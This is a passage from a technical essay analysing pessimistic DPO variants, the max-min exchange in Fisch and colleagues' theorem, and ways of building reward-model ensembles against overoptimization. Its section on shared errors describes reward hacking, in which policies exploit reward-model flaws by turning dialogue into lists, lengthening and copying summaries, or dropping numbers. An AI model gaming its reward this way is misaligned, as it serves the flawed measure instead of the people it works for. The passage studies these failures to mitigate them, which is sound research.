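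$$\max_\pi\min_{r\in S} G(\pi,r) \;\longrightarrow\; \min_{r\in S}\max_\pi G(\pi,r).$$

This makes the inner problem easy. Once $r$ is fixed, the baseline term is a constant, and the best response is the policy from the standard objective, $\pi_r \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Rewriting the reward in terms of that policy, as DPO does, gives $r = \beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. Averaging this expression over the responses of each policy gives

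$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[r] = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_r\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_r) + \beta\log Z.$$

When we put both into $G$, the $\log Z$ terms cancel and so do the two reverse KL terms. Only the forward KL remains:

$$\max_\pi G(\pi,r) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

The adversary therefore chooses the reward in $S$ whose best policy has the smallest forward KL from the reference, and by the theorem that policy is the solution. The forward KL appears here, even though the objective penalises the reverse KL, because the baseline term averages over the reference's responses rather than the policy's.

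The proof also relies on the unstated fact that the best response to the adversary's reward is the policy that solves the original problem. Preserving the problem's value in the exchange does not by itself ensure this. The KL penalty guarantees it by making the best response to each reward unique.

Suppose the reference gives A, B and C a probability of one third each, their rewards are 2, 0 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. The best policy gives A a probability of 0.787 and B and C 0.107 each. Its expected reward is 0.907 higher than the reference's and its reverse KL is 0.433, so $G = 0.907 - 0.433 = 0.474$. The forward KL is also 0.474.

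To see which rewards the rule favours, one can write the forward KL directly in terms of $r$:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_r) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(r)}{2\beta}.$$

When rewards vary little compared with $\beta$, the approximation holds, and the rule roughly selects the reward in the family that distinguishes least between the responses the reference would give. Fisch and colleagues explain the intuition slightly differently, saying that the forward KL favours reward models similar to the one the reference already maximises.

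This works well when the members of $S$ rank the responses the same way but differ in the size of the reward gaps. If one model gives rewards of (2, 0, 0) and another gives (1, 0, 0), the rule selects the second, and its policy gives A a probability of 0.576. That policy is worth 0.12 under the second model and 0.36 under the first. No other policy has a better worst case, because 0.12 is the most any policy can achieve under the second model.

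### Why the exchange needs a convex family

For any family, the value of the max-min problem is at most that of the min-max problem, because an adversary who moves last can do at least as much damage as one who moves first. The standard conditions for equality are that $G$ is linear in the reward and concave in the policy, and that both players choose from convex sets. Fisch and colleagues justify exchanging the max and min in one line, by saying that the objective is linear in the reward and convex in the policy. They presumably mean concave, since $G$ is concave in the policy and the argument requires it.

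Policies form a convex set, since any mixture of two policies is a policy. A family of rewards is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. A finite list of reward models that differ in the gaps they give cannot contain all of these averages, so it is not convex. The theorem, however, is stated for a finite list $r^1,\dots,r^k$.

The following counterexample is an original calculation, not taken from Fisch and colleagues or a published critique. The reference policy is uniform over A, B and C, $\beta = 1$, and the family contains two reward models, with rewards (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). The two induced policies have the same forward KL of 0.474, so the theorem allows either. The table compares the first policy with the reference and with the best policy for the averaged reward, (1, 1, 0).

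| Policy | Probability of A, B, C | Gain, model 1 | Gain, model 2 | Reverse KL | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem's choice | 0.787, 0.107, 0.107 | 0.907 | −0.454 | 0.433 | −0.89 |
| Reference | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best for the average | 0.422, 0.422, 0.155 | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.081 | +0.10 |

If model 2 is right, the theorem's policy gets an average reward of 0.21, which is worse than the 0.67 from leaving the reference policy unchanged. It also falls below the minimum that relative pessimism is meant to guarantee.

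The error comes from the exchange. After it, the adversary must choose model 1 or model 2 first, and the policy player, knowing the choice, can get 0.474. In the original problem, the adversary chooses after seeing the policy, so if the policy bets on A, the adversary picks model 2. The most the policy player can get is 0.10, by betting on both. If the family also contained every weighted average of the two models, an adversary who had to choose first would pick (1, 1, 0), the flattest of them, and both problems would have the value 0.10.

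The damage depends on how strongly the models disagree. If their top scores are 0.5 instead of 2, the theorem's policy has a worst-case value of −0.06, while the best achievable is 0.007. With top scores of 4, the values are −2.18 and 0.33.

The theorem's rule can still give the right answer for a finite list. To check, one can compute the selected policy's gain under every member of the list. If the gain is smallest under the member that induced the policy, the policy solves the max-min problem, because no policy can have a higher gain under that member. The pair (2, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0) passes this check. Families whose members rank different responses highest are the ones likely to fail it, and those are the families for which a developer would want pessimism.

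One repair is to let $S$ be the set of all weighted averages of the trained models. The theorem then holds, and the rule is to find the weighted average whose best policy has the smallest forward KL from the reference. A developer could fit the weights along with the policy, which adds only one parameter per reward model.

The paper does not discuss this point. The version Fisch and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025 still states the theorem for a finite list, and the proof puts no condition on $S$. A caption describes the set of induced policies as potentially infinite, but an infinite set need not be convex either.

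Others have handled the same exchange more carefully. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from a very similar max-min objective and claim that it equals the min-max version only under regularity assumptions on the class of rewards. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, avoid the exchange by taking the minimum over an ensemble separately for each response. This produces a single combined reward, so only the maximization over policies remains. The resulting problem is different and more cautious, as the earlier example with A, B and C showed.

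### The relaxed loss

To turn the rule into something a network can be trained on, Fisch and colleagues first restate what it means for a policy to be on the list. If the response pairs cover all responses, a policy is the best policy for $r^i$ exactly when its distillation loss against $r^i$ is zero. It is therefore on the list when the smallest of its distillation losses is zero. The theorem asks for the smallest forward KL subject to that condition, and Fisch and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty of strength $\alpha$. Dividing everything by $\alpha$ gives

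$$\mathcal{L} = \min_{r^i\in S}\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r^i,\pi) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi), \qquad \gamma = \beta/\alpha.$$

This is the dp-DPO loss when $S$ contains one reward model and the e-DPO loss when it contains several. With one model and $\gamma = 0$, it reduces to plain distillation (d-DPO).

Both terms take little compute. The forward KL equals the average of $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over responses drawn from the reference, plus a term that doesn't depend on $\pi$. Developers can sample those responses once, before training, and the penalty is then an ordinary supervised loss on them. The reverse KL averages over the trained policy's responses, so estimating it would require new samples as the policy changes.

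The penalty also determines the total probability of a pair, which plain distillation does not. In the earlier example with a winner, a loser and some unrelated text, the policy that gave the unrelated text a probability of 0.986 had a distillation loss of zero but a forward KL of 2.31. Among all policies with the same ratio between winner and loser, the forward KL is smallest, at 0.08, when the winner has 0.487, the loser 0.179 and the unrelated text the one third it started with. Any positive $\gamma$ is enough to select this policy over others with the same distillation loss.

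The reverse KL would penalize the bad policy much less. With a uniform reference over three responses, it is at most $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, and for the policy above it is 1.02. The forward KL grows without limit as the policy's probability of any response that has nonzero probability under the reference goes to zero.

#### The minimum in each batch

The loss above has one minimum for the whole dataset, so every prompt has the same reward model as its target. In practice, Fisch and colleagues compute the minimum separately for each minibatch, the small group of examples used for one training step, which held 16 pairs in their experiments. Different batches can then have different targets, and the policy can end up following a mix of reward models that matches no single one.

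Suppose there are two prompts, each with two responses that are equally likely under the reference. Model 1 has a reward gap of 2 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, and model 2 has the reverse. A policy that stays at the reference has implicit gaps of 0 and 0, so its distillation loss over the whole dataset is 2 against either model. If each batch contains one pair, the loss is 0, because model 2 matches the policy on the first prompt and model 1 on the second. A policy with gaps of 2 and 2 also has a loss of 0 with these batches, and the forward KL penalty then favours staying at the reference.

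At $\beta = 1$, taking the minimum per batch happens to be safer than the intended loss. The reference has a worst-case value of 0. A policy that copies model 1 on both prompts has a worst-case value of −0.16, because it is penalized for moving away from the reference on the first prompt and gains nothing if model 2 is right. The best policy has a gap of 1 on each prompt, matching the average of the models, and a worst-case value of 0.12. In this example, the per-batch minimum avoids copying model 1 but also misses the best policy. The result also depends on the batch size, since very large batches bring back the minimum over the whole dataset.

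### The rewards that the penalty adds to the family

With $\gamma > 0$ the policy no longer matches any member of $S$ exactly. Fisch and colleagues show that it instead solves the theorem's constrained problem for a larger family,

$$S_\gamma = \bigcup_{r^i\in S}\Big\{\tilde r : \mathbb{E}_\rho\big[(\Delta r^i - \Delta\tilde r)^2\big]\le\lambda\Big\},$$

where $\Delta r$ is the reward gap $r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$. The family contains every reward function whose gaps are, on average, within a squared error of $\lambda$ of those of some member.

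Let $\pi^*$ minimise the relaxed loss, and let $\lambda$ be the smallest distillation loss it attains over $S$. Suppose another policy had a smaller forward KL and a distillation loss of at most $\lambda$. It would then have a smaller relaxed loss than $\pi^*$, which is impossible. So $\pi^*$ has the least forward KL among all policies with a distillation loss of at most $\lambda$, which are the policies whose implicit rewards lie in $S_\gamma$.

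The value of $\lambda$ is the distillation loss that remains when training has converged, so a developer controls it only indirectly, through $\gamma$. It stays the same or grows as $\gamma$ increases. For example, with one prompt, two responses that are equally likely under the reference, a reward gap of 3 and $\beta = 1$, setting $\gamma = 2.36$ gives a best implicit gap of 2.5 and $\lambda = 0.25$. The family then contains all gaps from 2.5 to 3.5, and the policy's implicit gap is the smallest of them. With a single reward model, pessimism therefore amounts to shrinking the reward gaps towards zero.

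This shrinkage may be slight at the values of $\gamma$ used in the experiments. Fisch and colleagues raised $\gamma$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 during training, and at $\gamma = 0.01$ the best gap in the example is 2.998. At these values, the penalty probably matters more for keeping probability on responses outside the pairs than for lowering the gaps. A small $\beta$ makes the penalty stronger because the same gap requires a larger change in probability.

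#### Which of these families are convex

The convexity objection applies to only some of the methods. dp-DPO uses a single reward model, so $S_\gamma$ is one ball around it. If two rewards are in the ball, so is their average, because its gaps are the averages of their gaps and the squared error of an average is never more than the average of the squared errors. The family is therefore convex, so the exchange of max and min is valid and dp-DPO does solve a max-min problem.

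The family for e-DPO is a union of balls, one around each reward model in the ensemble, and a union of convex sets is generally not convex. In the counterexample, if pairs are drawn uniformly, the averaged reward (1, 1, 0) has a mean squared gap error of 1.33 from each model, so $S_\gamma$ contains it only when $\lambda$ is at least 1.33. When $\gamma$ is small, $\lambda$ is also small, and the union is two separate regions.

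e-DPO seeks the policy with the least forward KL over the union of balls. That policy must lie in one of the balls and have the least forward KL there. Because each ball is convex, the policy solves the max-min problem for that ball. The e-DPO loss therefore protects against small errors in the one reward model it ends up following, but does not generally protect against another model being right.

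### Which member e-DPO follows

The max-min objective and the e-DPO loss both take a minimum, but with opposite effects. The minimum in the objective selects the reward that is worst for the policy, while the minimum in the loss selects the reward model that the policy already matches best. The gradient then moves the policy closer to that model, and the other models contribute nothing to that step.

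At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so its implicit gaps are all zero and the closest model is the one whose own gaps have the smallest mean square. If the response pairs are drawn from the reference, this mean square is twice the variance of the model's reward under the reference. In that case, training begins by following the model with the lowest reward variance, which approximately agrees with the theorem's rule. Each step towards that model reduces the loss against it, which tends to keep it the closest.

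Suppose two models score the same pair of equally likely responses with gaps of 3 and −1. As a function of the policy's gap $g$, the distillation part of the loss is $\min\{(g-3)^2,(g+1)^2\}$, which has minima at 3 and −1 and a peak between them at 1. Training starts at $g = 0$, so it ends near −1. At $\beta = 1$, a policy with a gap of −1 gives the first response a probability of 0.27, even though the models score that response higher by 1 on average. If the model with a gap of 3 is right, this policy's value is −0.80. The max-min solution is the reference policy, which has a value of 0, because some weighted average of the two models has a gap of zero.

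Because e-DPO follows the flattest model, a poorly trained model can dominate. If four models have a gap of 3 on a pair and a fifth, trained too briefly, has a gap of 0.5, e-DPO follows the fifth. This choice is cautious but may not be informative, since a model can be flat because of what it has learned or because it has learned very little.

The closest reward model may differ from batch to batch, so in a real training run the policy need not follow only one. Fisch and colleagues recorded which reward model best matched the policy's implicit reward on each training example, and found that it varied across examples. They attribute e-DPO's success to this variation, because it lets the policy learn from reward models that lack the bias in the policy's own training data. In this explanation the benefit comes from selecting among models, while in the theorem it comes from guarding against the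 worst case.

### Pessimism without a reward model

The same penalty can be added to DPO itself. The loss of p-DPO is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{p-DPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

By the argument used for $S_\gamma$, Fisch and colleagues find that it corresponds to the family of all rewards whose DPO loss is within $\lambda$ of the minimum. This family is convex, because the DPO loss of an averaged reward is at most the average of the DPO losses, so the exchange is valid here too. For a pair labelled once, the minimum is 0 and only an infinite gap reaches it. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the family contains every gap above 2.25, and the forward KL selects 2.25. This gap fits the label almost as well as an infinite one and requires less movement from the reference.

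Liu and colleagues reach essentially the same loss by another route. In their max-min objective, the adversary can use any reward in a broad class but is penalized by that reward's Bradley-Terry loss on the preference data. Rewards that contradict the annotators are therefore penalized heavily, with no sharp boundary between plausible and implausible rewards. Exchanging the max and min gives the DPO loss plus $\eta\beta$ times the average of $-\log\pi$ over the baseline's responses, where $\eta$ weights the policy's value against the loss on the data. When the reference serves as the baseline, the inner maximum is again the forward KL, and the loss matches p-DPO with $\gamma = \eta\beta$, up to a constant. They call the added term an imitation loss and note that several earlier methods had used similar terms without a theoretical reason.

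They also explain why the penalty succeeds where $\beta$ fails. Changing $\beta$ in DPO changes only the size of the gradient on each pair, while the imitation loss changes its direction by adding a pull towards the baseline's responses.

#### The finite optimum

For a single pair, Fisch and colleagues calculate where the p-DPO loss settles. DPO pushes the rejected response's log probability down with a force of $\beta\,\sigma(-g)$, where $g$ is the implicit reward gap. The penalty pushes it up with a constant force of $\gamma = \beta/\alpha$. The two balance when $\sigma(-g) = 1/\alpha$, which gives

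$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(\alpha-1), \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

With $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 20$, which gives $\gamma = 0.05$, the log ratio is 2.94. This corresponds to a 95% probability that an annotator would pick the winner. At $\beta = 0.1$ and the same $\alpha$, the implicit gap is still 2.94 but the log ratio is 29.4.

Fisch and colleagues acknowledge two simplifications in the calculation. It computes the KL term on the two responses in the pair, as though they were samples from the reference, and it optimises the probability ratios directly rather than through a network's parameters. It also holds the winner's probability fixed. One consequence is that the formula ranks the loser above the winner when $\alpha$ is between 1 and 2.

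If a prompt has only two responses, each with probability 0.5 under the reference, we can compute the optimum with the exact KL. At $\beta = 1$, it satisfies $\sigma(-g) = \gamma/(2+2\gamma)$, which gives a gap of 3.71 for $\gamma = 0.05$. This is somewhat larger than the approximation's 2.94, mainly because the exact KL gives each response a weight of one half, while the approximation gives it a full weight. The exact gap is finite and favours the winner for every positive $\gamma$, so the main conclusion still holds.

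In this single-pair setting, p-DPO gives every pair the same target gap regardless of how much better the winner was, whereas distillation takes each pair's target gap from the reward model.

#### Comparison with IPO

IPO also uses a fixed target for every pair. Its squared loss is $(\log\text{ratio} - 1/\tau)^2$, where $\tau$ is a constant that the developer chooses. If $1/\tau = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(\alpha-1)$, IPO and p-DPO have the same optimum on a single pair, but Fisch and colleagues show that they behave differently when a response appears in several pairs.

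Suppose annotators prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$ and $y_3$ to $y_2$. IPO can fit both comparisons exactly by spacing the responses $1/\tau$ apart, which puts $y_3$ ahead of $y_1$ by $2/\tau$. If annotators also compare $y_3$ with $y_1$ directly and prefer $y_3$, as one would expect, IPO's target for that pair is only $1/\tau$, so the loss pulls the two together. The best compromise reduces the spacing to $\frac{2}{3}\cdot 1/\tau$ and the total distance to $\frac{4}{3}\cdot 1/\tau$, so a comparison that should strengthen the ranking weakens it. The effect grows with the number of responses. In a chain of $n$ responses, adding all the implied comparisons shrinks the distance between best and worst from $(n-1)/\tau$ to $2(n-1)/(n\tau)$. For ten responses, that distance falls from 9 to 1.8 times the target.

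In p-DPO, the DPO part of the loss can only push a winner and a loser further apart, so an additional pair never directly pulls them together. Fisch and colleagues solved the three-response problem numerically for $\beta$ from 1 to 30 and $\alpha$ from 5 to 1,000, and found that the extra comparison made no perceptible difference. The table shows a separate calculation with a uniform reference, $\beta = 1$, $\alpha = 20$, the same single-pair target for both methods, and the DPO loss averaged over the pairs.

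| | Probability of $y_3$, two comparisons | Probability of $y_3$, three comparisons | Log ratio of $y_3$ to $y_1$, two | Log ratio, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 0.948 | 0.862 | 5.89 | 3.93 |
| p-DPO | 0.938 | 0.914 | 6.12 | 5.46 |

The small fall for p-DPO comes from averaging the loss over pairs. The policy already ranks the third pair correctly by a wide margin, so this pair adds little gradient but reduces the weight of the other two. If we sum the loss instead, the distance between $y_3$ and $y_1$ increases slightly.

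Distillation avoids the conflict because the gap between $y_3$ and $y_1$ under an explicit reward is always the sum of the two smaller gaps, so the policy can match all three at once.

### What the theorem does not guarantee

Even with a convex family, the theorem only identifies the policy with the best worst case over a given $S$. It does not relate the number of preference pairs to the quality of the policy, so a developer cannot use it to decide how much data is enough. Nor does $\lambda$ give a probability that the true reward lies in $S_\gamma$, since it results from $\gamma$ and the training data. Liu and colleagues do claim finite-sample guarantees for their algorithm. The theorem also concerns the space of all policies, and deriving the relaxed loss from it requires assuming that the response pairs cover every possible response.

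The theorem offers no protection if $S$ contains nothing close to the true reward. In the earlier example of a reward model biased toward long answers, plain distillation gives the worse of two responses a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.27. With the forward KL penalty at $\gamma = 2.4$, more than two hundred times the largest value in the experiments, the implicit gap falls from 2 to 1.6 and the probability to 0.83. Increasing $\gamma$ further moves the probability toward 0.5 but never below it, because the penalty pulls the policy toward the reference, which gives the two responses equal probability. Pessimism around a wrong reward model can reduce its error, but correcting the preference requires a member of $S$ that scores the better response higher.

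## How the family of reward models is constructed

As the wordy-reply example showed, a family of reward models is useful only if some member comes close to the true preferences and the members err in different ways. A reward model's errors come from its pretraining, its labelled pairs and random choices during fine-tuning. Developers can vary all three, but some are much more expensive to vary than others.

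### Fine-tuning seeds

The simplest way to build an ensemble is to fine-tune the same pretrained model on the same preference pairs several times, changing only the random seed. Coste and colleagues did this in 2023, in what they describe as the first study of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimization in language models. The seed determined the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training pairs. Every member trained on all 46,000 prompts, because models trained on less data tend to be worse. An ensemble of five requires five fine-tuning runs, which take much less compute than pretraining one larger reward model.

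The reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model that supplied the labels had 7 billion. When ensembles of the 44-million-parameter models picked the best of many sampled responses, the final gold score was up to about 30% higher than the average for a single model. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the improvement reached about 75%. Ensembles still helped when the reward models were larger or were trained on more data. Four members did noticeably better than three, but adding a fifth helped little.

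The random label flips probably helped the ensemble. They don't depend on any feature of a response, such as its length, so they cause little systematic error that the members share. Human annotators may well favour features like length, and every model trained on their labels can then learn the same bias.

### Pretraining seeds

Gleave and Irving reported poor results from reward ensembles in 2022 and suspected that the shared pretrained model was the cause. To test this, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5 from scratch with five seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The seed changed both the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model with five more seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. This let them compare ensembles built from one pretraining run with ensembles built from five.

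On held-out pairs, the 25 models were about equally accurate. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They disagreed much more when each had to pick the best of 64 sampled summaries. Two models from the same pretraining run picked the same summary 43% of the time, and two from different runs 26%. Models gave their own picks an average score of 2.88. Other models from the same run gave those picks an average of 2.63, and models from different runs gave them 2.35. Models from the same run thus share part of the overestimate, so comparing them with each other doesn't reveal that part.

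The table compares a typical single reward model with the mean of five. The first two columns give the share of prompts on which the response picked by 3-billion-parameter models beat one from the starting policy. The last two give the average reward of summaries after reinforcement learning with the weakest KL penalty in the study. All scores come from a larger T5 reward model.

| Reward | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 | Summaries, RL, 770M models | Summaries, RL, 3B models |
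|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% | 77.9% | 1.43 | 1.73 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% | 1.56 | 2.36 |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% | 2.04 | 2.37 |

For best-of-64 summaries at the two larger sizes, every ensemble of pretraining seeds beat every ensemble of fine-tuning seeds, so the source of diversity mattered more there than whether the scores were combined by mean, median or minimum. This advantage nearly vanished in reinforcement learning with the 3-billion-parameter models, and the two kinds of ensemble performed about equally on a third task, which rewarded factual consistency.

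The judge had trained on the same preference data as the models it judged, so it may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, which had not trained on those data, as the judge. They again found that ensembles helped, but saw more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the text worse.

Varying the pretraining seed requires one full pretraining run per member. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained checkpoints, but a developer who wants much larger reward models would have to pay for several pretraining runs. Building reward models on different public base models might provide the same diversity more cheaply, but their rewards would probably also differ in scale, which would distort the worst case.

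### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein et al. report that ensembles reduce but do not eliminate reward hacking, in which the policy exploits a reward model's errors. To show the reward hacking that remains, they looked for ways the outputs after reinforcement learning differed sharply from both the starting policy's outputs and the preference data. They found five, and all members of the pretraining ensemble rewarded each one.

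In dialogue, about half of outputs became lists, compared with about 8% of responses in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the original. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid false statements.

The list example shows that such errors are hard to predict. Preferred and rejected responses were lists about equally often, so the overall frequencies did not indicate that the models would learn to reward lists. Preferred summaries tended to be slightly longer and to copy slightly more, and reinforcement learning greatly amplified both tendencies.

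Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that ensemble members tend to disagree mainly about responses near the boundary between good and bad. Optimisation pushes the policy far from the training data, where the members may all extrapolate in the same direction, so the ensemble may be less informative there.

### Adapters and shared networks

Later work has tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. Zhai and colleagues (2023) built reward ensembles from low-rank adapters, which leave the pretrained weights frozen and add to each weight matrix the product of two narrow trainable matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 trainable parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Five members can then share one copy of the base model in memory. Ramé and colleagues (2024) averaged the weights of several fine-tuned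 reward models into one network. That network gives each response a single score, so it provides no family of models for a worst-case objective.

Eisenstein and colleagues point out that both approaches use only fine-tuning ensembles. All members are fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, so they share the errors that come from pretraining.

Members can even share everything except the output layer. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues put three linear output layers, or heads, on one network. They used 1.3-billion-parameter models for the reward and the policy, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. With a single reward model, the gold reward rose and then fell during reinforcement learning, and the three heads reduced this decline. They stopped at three heads because they said Coste and colleagues had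 found no gain from a fourth or fifth member, but Coste and colleagues report a clear gain from the fourth.

The mean of several linear heads on a shared network is itself a linear head on that network. If head $i$ gives the score $w_i\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is the network's shared representation, then the mean score is $\bar w\cdot\phi(x,y)$, where $\bar w$ is the mean of the $w_i$. After training, only rules that use the disagreement between heads, such as the minimum or the variance rule, do anything that a single head could not.

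Memory is a smaller problem for distillation than for reinforcement learning, where all the reward models in the family have to score new samples throughout training. In distillation, a developer can load one reward model at a time, so there is less reason to accept near-identical models to save memory.

### Different training data

Another option is to train each member on different preference pairs. If each member gets a random sample drawn with replacement and as large as the original dataset, it sees on average about 63% of the distinct pairs. Coste and colleagues rejected this approach because of this kind of data loss. Splitting the data into separate parts leaves each member with even fewer pairs, though some methods do this with policies instead of reward models.

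Random resampling also doesn't remove systematic errors. If annotators prefer the longer answer in 80% of pairs regardless of quality, about 80% of the pairs in any random sample will favor the longer answer, and every member can learn the same bias.

When a developer suspects a particular bias, they can deliberately vary its strength across the subsets. Fisch and colleagues did this with length, training five reward models on subsets in which the longer response won between 20% and 80% of the time. The models' errors then differ, and one of the subsets may well be close to unbiased. But this leaves less data for training. Suppose that the longer response wins in 8,000 of 10,000 pairs. A subset in which it wins only 20% of the time can include all 2,000 pairs in which the shorter response wins but only 500 of the others, for a total of 2,500. The developer also has to know which feature to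 vary, and few would have thought to vary the use of lists.

Saving checkpoints at several points in one training run takes even less compute, but the members share both their data and their pretraining. None of these constructions gives the probability that the family contains the true reward. Conformal methods address this with held-out data.

Choosing subsets doesn't help if the data contain no comparisons between two kinds of response. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) gives the example of annotators who compare step-by-step answers with each other and direct answers with each other, but never one kind with the other. Adding 1 to the reward of every step-by-step answer and subtracting 1 from the reward of every direct answer leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, because the reward gap within each compared pair stays the same. If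 all answers are equally good and the reference policy gives each kind half of its probability, the best policy for the shifted reward at $\beta = 1$ gives a step-by-step answer 88% of the time. If the members happen to learn different shifts, their disagreement reveals the problem. If they learn the same shift, only new comparisons between the two kinds can correct it.

### How fast an average approaches the true reward

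Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove a result that seems to justify ensembles in general. Let $r_1,\dots,r_n$ be reward models drawn independently from the same training process, let $R_n$ be their average, and let $V(r)$ be the true average reward of the best policy for a reward $r$ under the standard objective. If the rewards are bounded and each model is correct on average, meaning $\mathbb{E}[r_i(x,y)] = r^*(x,y)$ for every response, then

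$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|V(R_n)-V(r^*)\big| \;\le\; \frac{W}{\beta}\cdot\mathrm{sd}(r^*)\cdot\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here $\mathrm{sd}(r^*)$ is the standard deviation of the true reward over the reference policy's responses, and $s$ is the root-mean-square error of one model on those responses. $W$ is an upper bound on the factor by which any response's probability can increase relative to the reference policy.

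The proof starts by writing the policy's true gain over the reference as a covariance. Let $w = \pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the factor by which the policy changes each response's probability. Its average under the reference is 1, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[r^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r^*] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(r^*,w).$$

Rewards that are close to each other on the reference's responses produce similar factors $w$, and therefore similar gains. This step gives the constant $W/\beta$. The squared error of $R_n$ is the average of $\langle r_i-r^*,\,r_j-r^*\rangle$ over all $n^2$ pairs of models, where the brackets denote the average product under the reference. Because the models are independent and correct on average, every term with $i\neq j$ is zero in expectation, so the expected squared error is $s^2/n$.

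If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, the general limit on $W$ is $e^{2/\beta}$, so the constant $W/\beta$ can be as large as 7.4 at $\beta = 1$ and about 4.9 billion at $\beta = 0.1$. With the second constant, the bound is uninformative for any ensemble that a developer could train, since the true reward can't differ by more than 2. The theorem covers only the mean, not the minimum or the variance rule, and the paper's experiments test other results.

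Shared errors violate the assumption that the reward models are correct on average. Models that differ only in their fine-tuning seeds may well be independent draws from their training process, but they share a pretrained model and a set of labels, so the average output of that process contains any errors these introduce. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and leave systematic bias to future work.

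A short calculation shows the effect. Write model $i$'s error on the reward gap between two responses as $b + u_i$, where $b$ is common to all models and the $u_i$ are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The error of the average is $b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i$, so its expected square is

$$b^2+\frac{s^2}{n}.$$

With $s = 2$, the typical size of the error is as follows.

| Number of models | No common error | Common error of 3 |
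|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.61 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 3.13 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 3.00 |

The earlier length-biased reward model estimated a gap of +2 where the true gap was −1, an error of 3. Averaging more models with the same bias only brings the estimate closer to +2. More generally, the same proof shows that the averaged ensemble converges to the policy that is best for the average model its training process produces.

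Pessimistic rules don't correct the shared bias $b$ either when the models agree. Suppose five models estimate the reward gap in favor of the worse response at 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. The variance is 0.02, so the variance rule changes almost nothing, and even the lowest gap of 1.8 gives the worse response a 0.86 probability of being preferred. Training on subsets that vary a suspected bias is more promising because $b$ then differs between members. If three members have length errors of +3, 0 and −3, the errors cancel in their average.

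### Novelty signals from a single model

Some methods estimate uncertainty with one reward model. Monte Carlo dropout, for instance, scores a response several times while randomly switching off parts of the network, and treats the spread of the scores as uncertainty. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that it may fail in the same way as ensembles because it doesn't measure how far a response is from the training data, and they recommend looking for methods that do.

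A method from Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, comes close to this. They freeze a reward model and train a small second network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of a response. The predictor trains only on typical responses, which are samples from the language model itself, so it needs prompts but no labels. On unusual responses its predictions are worse, and its squared error $\nu(x,y)$ serves as a measure of novelty. The adjusted reward is

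$$\tilde r(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - c\,\nu(x,y),$$

where $\hat r$ is the original score and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing $\nu$ costs about as much as one more reward model evaluation. Like the offline penalty described earlier, it reverses an exploration bonus from reinforcement learning.

Yu and colleagues used the adjusted reward to pick the best of up to 512 responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 512 candidate responses.

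| Benchmark | Reward only | Reward and novelty penalty | Novelty penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

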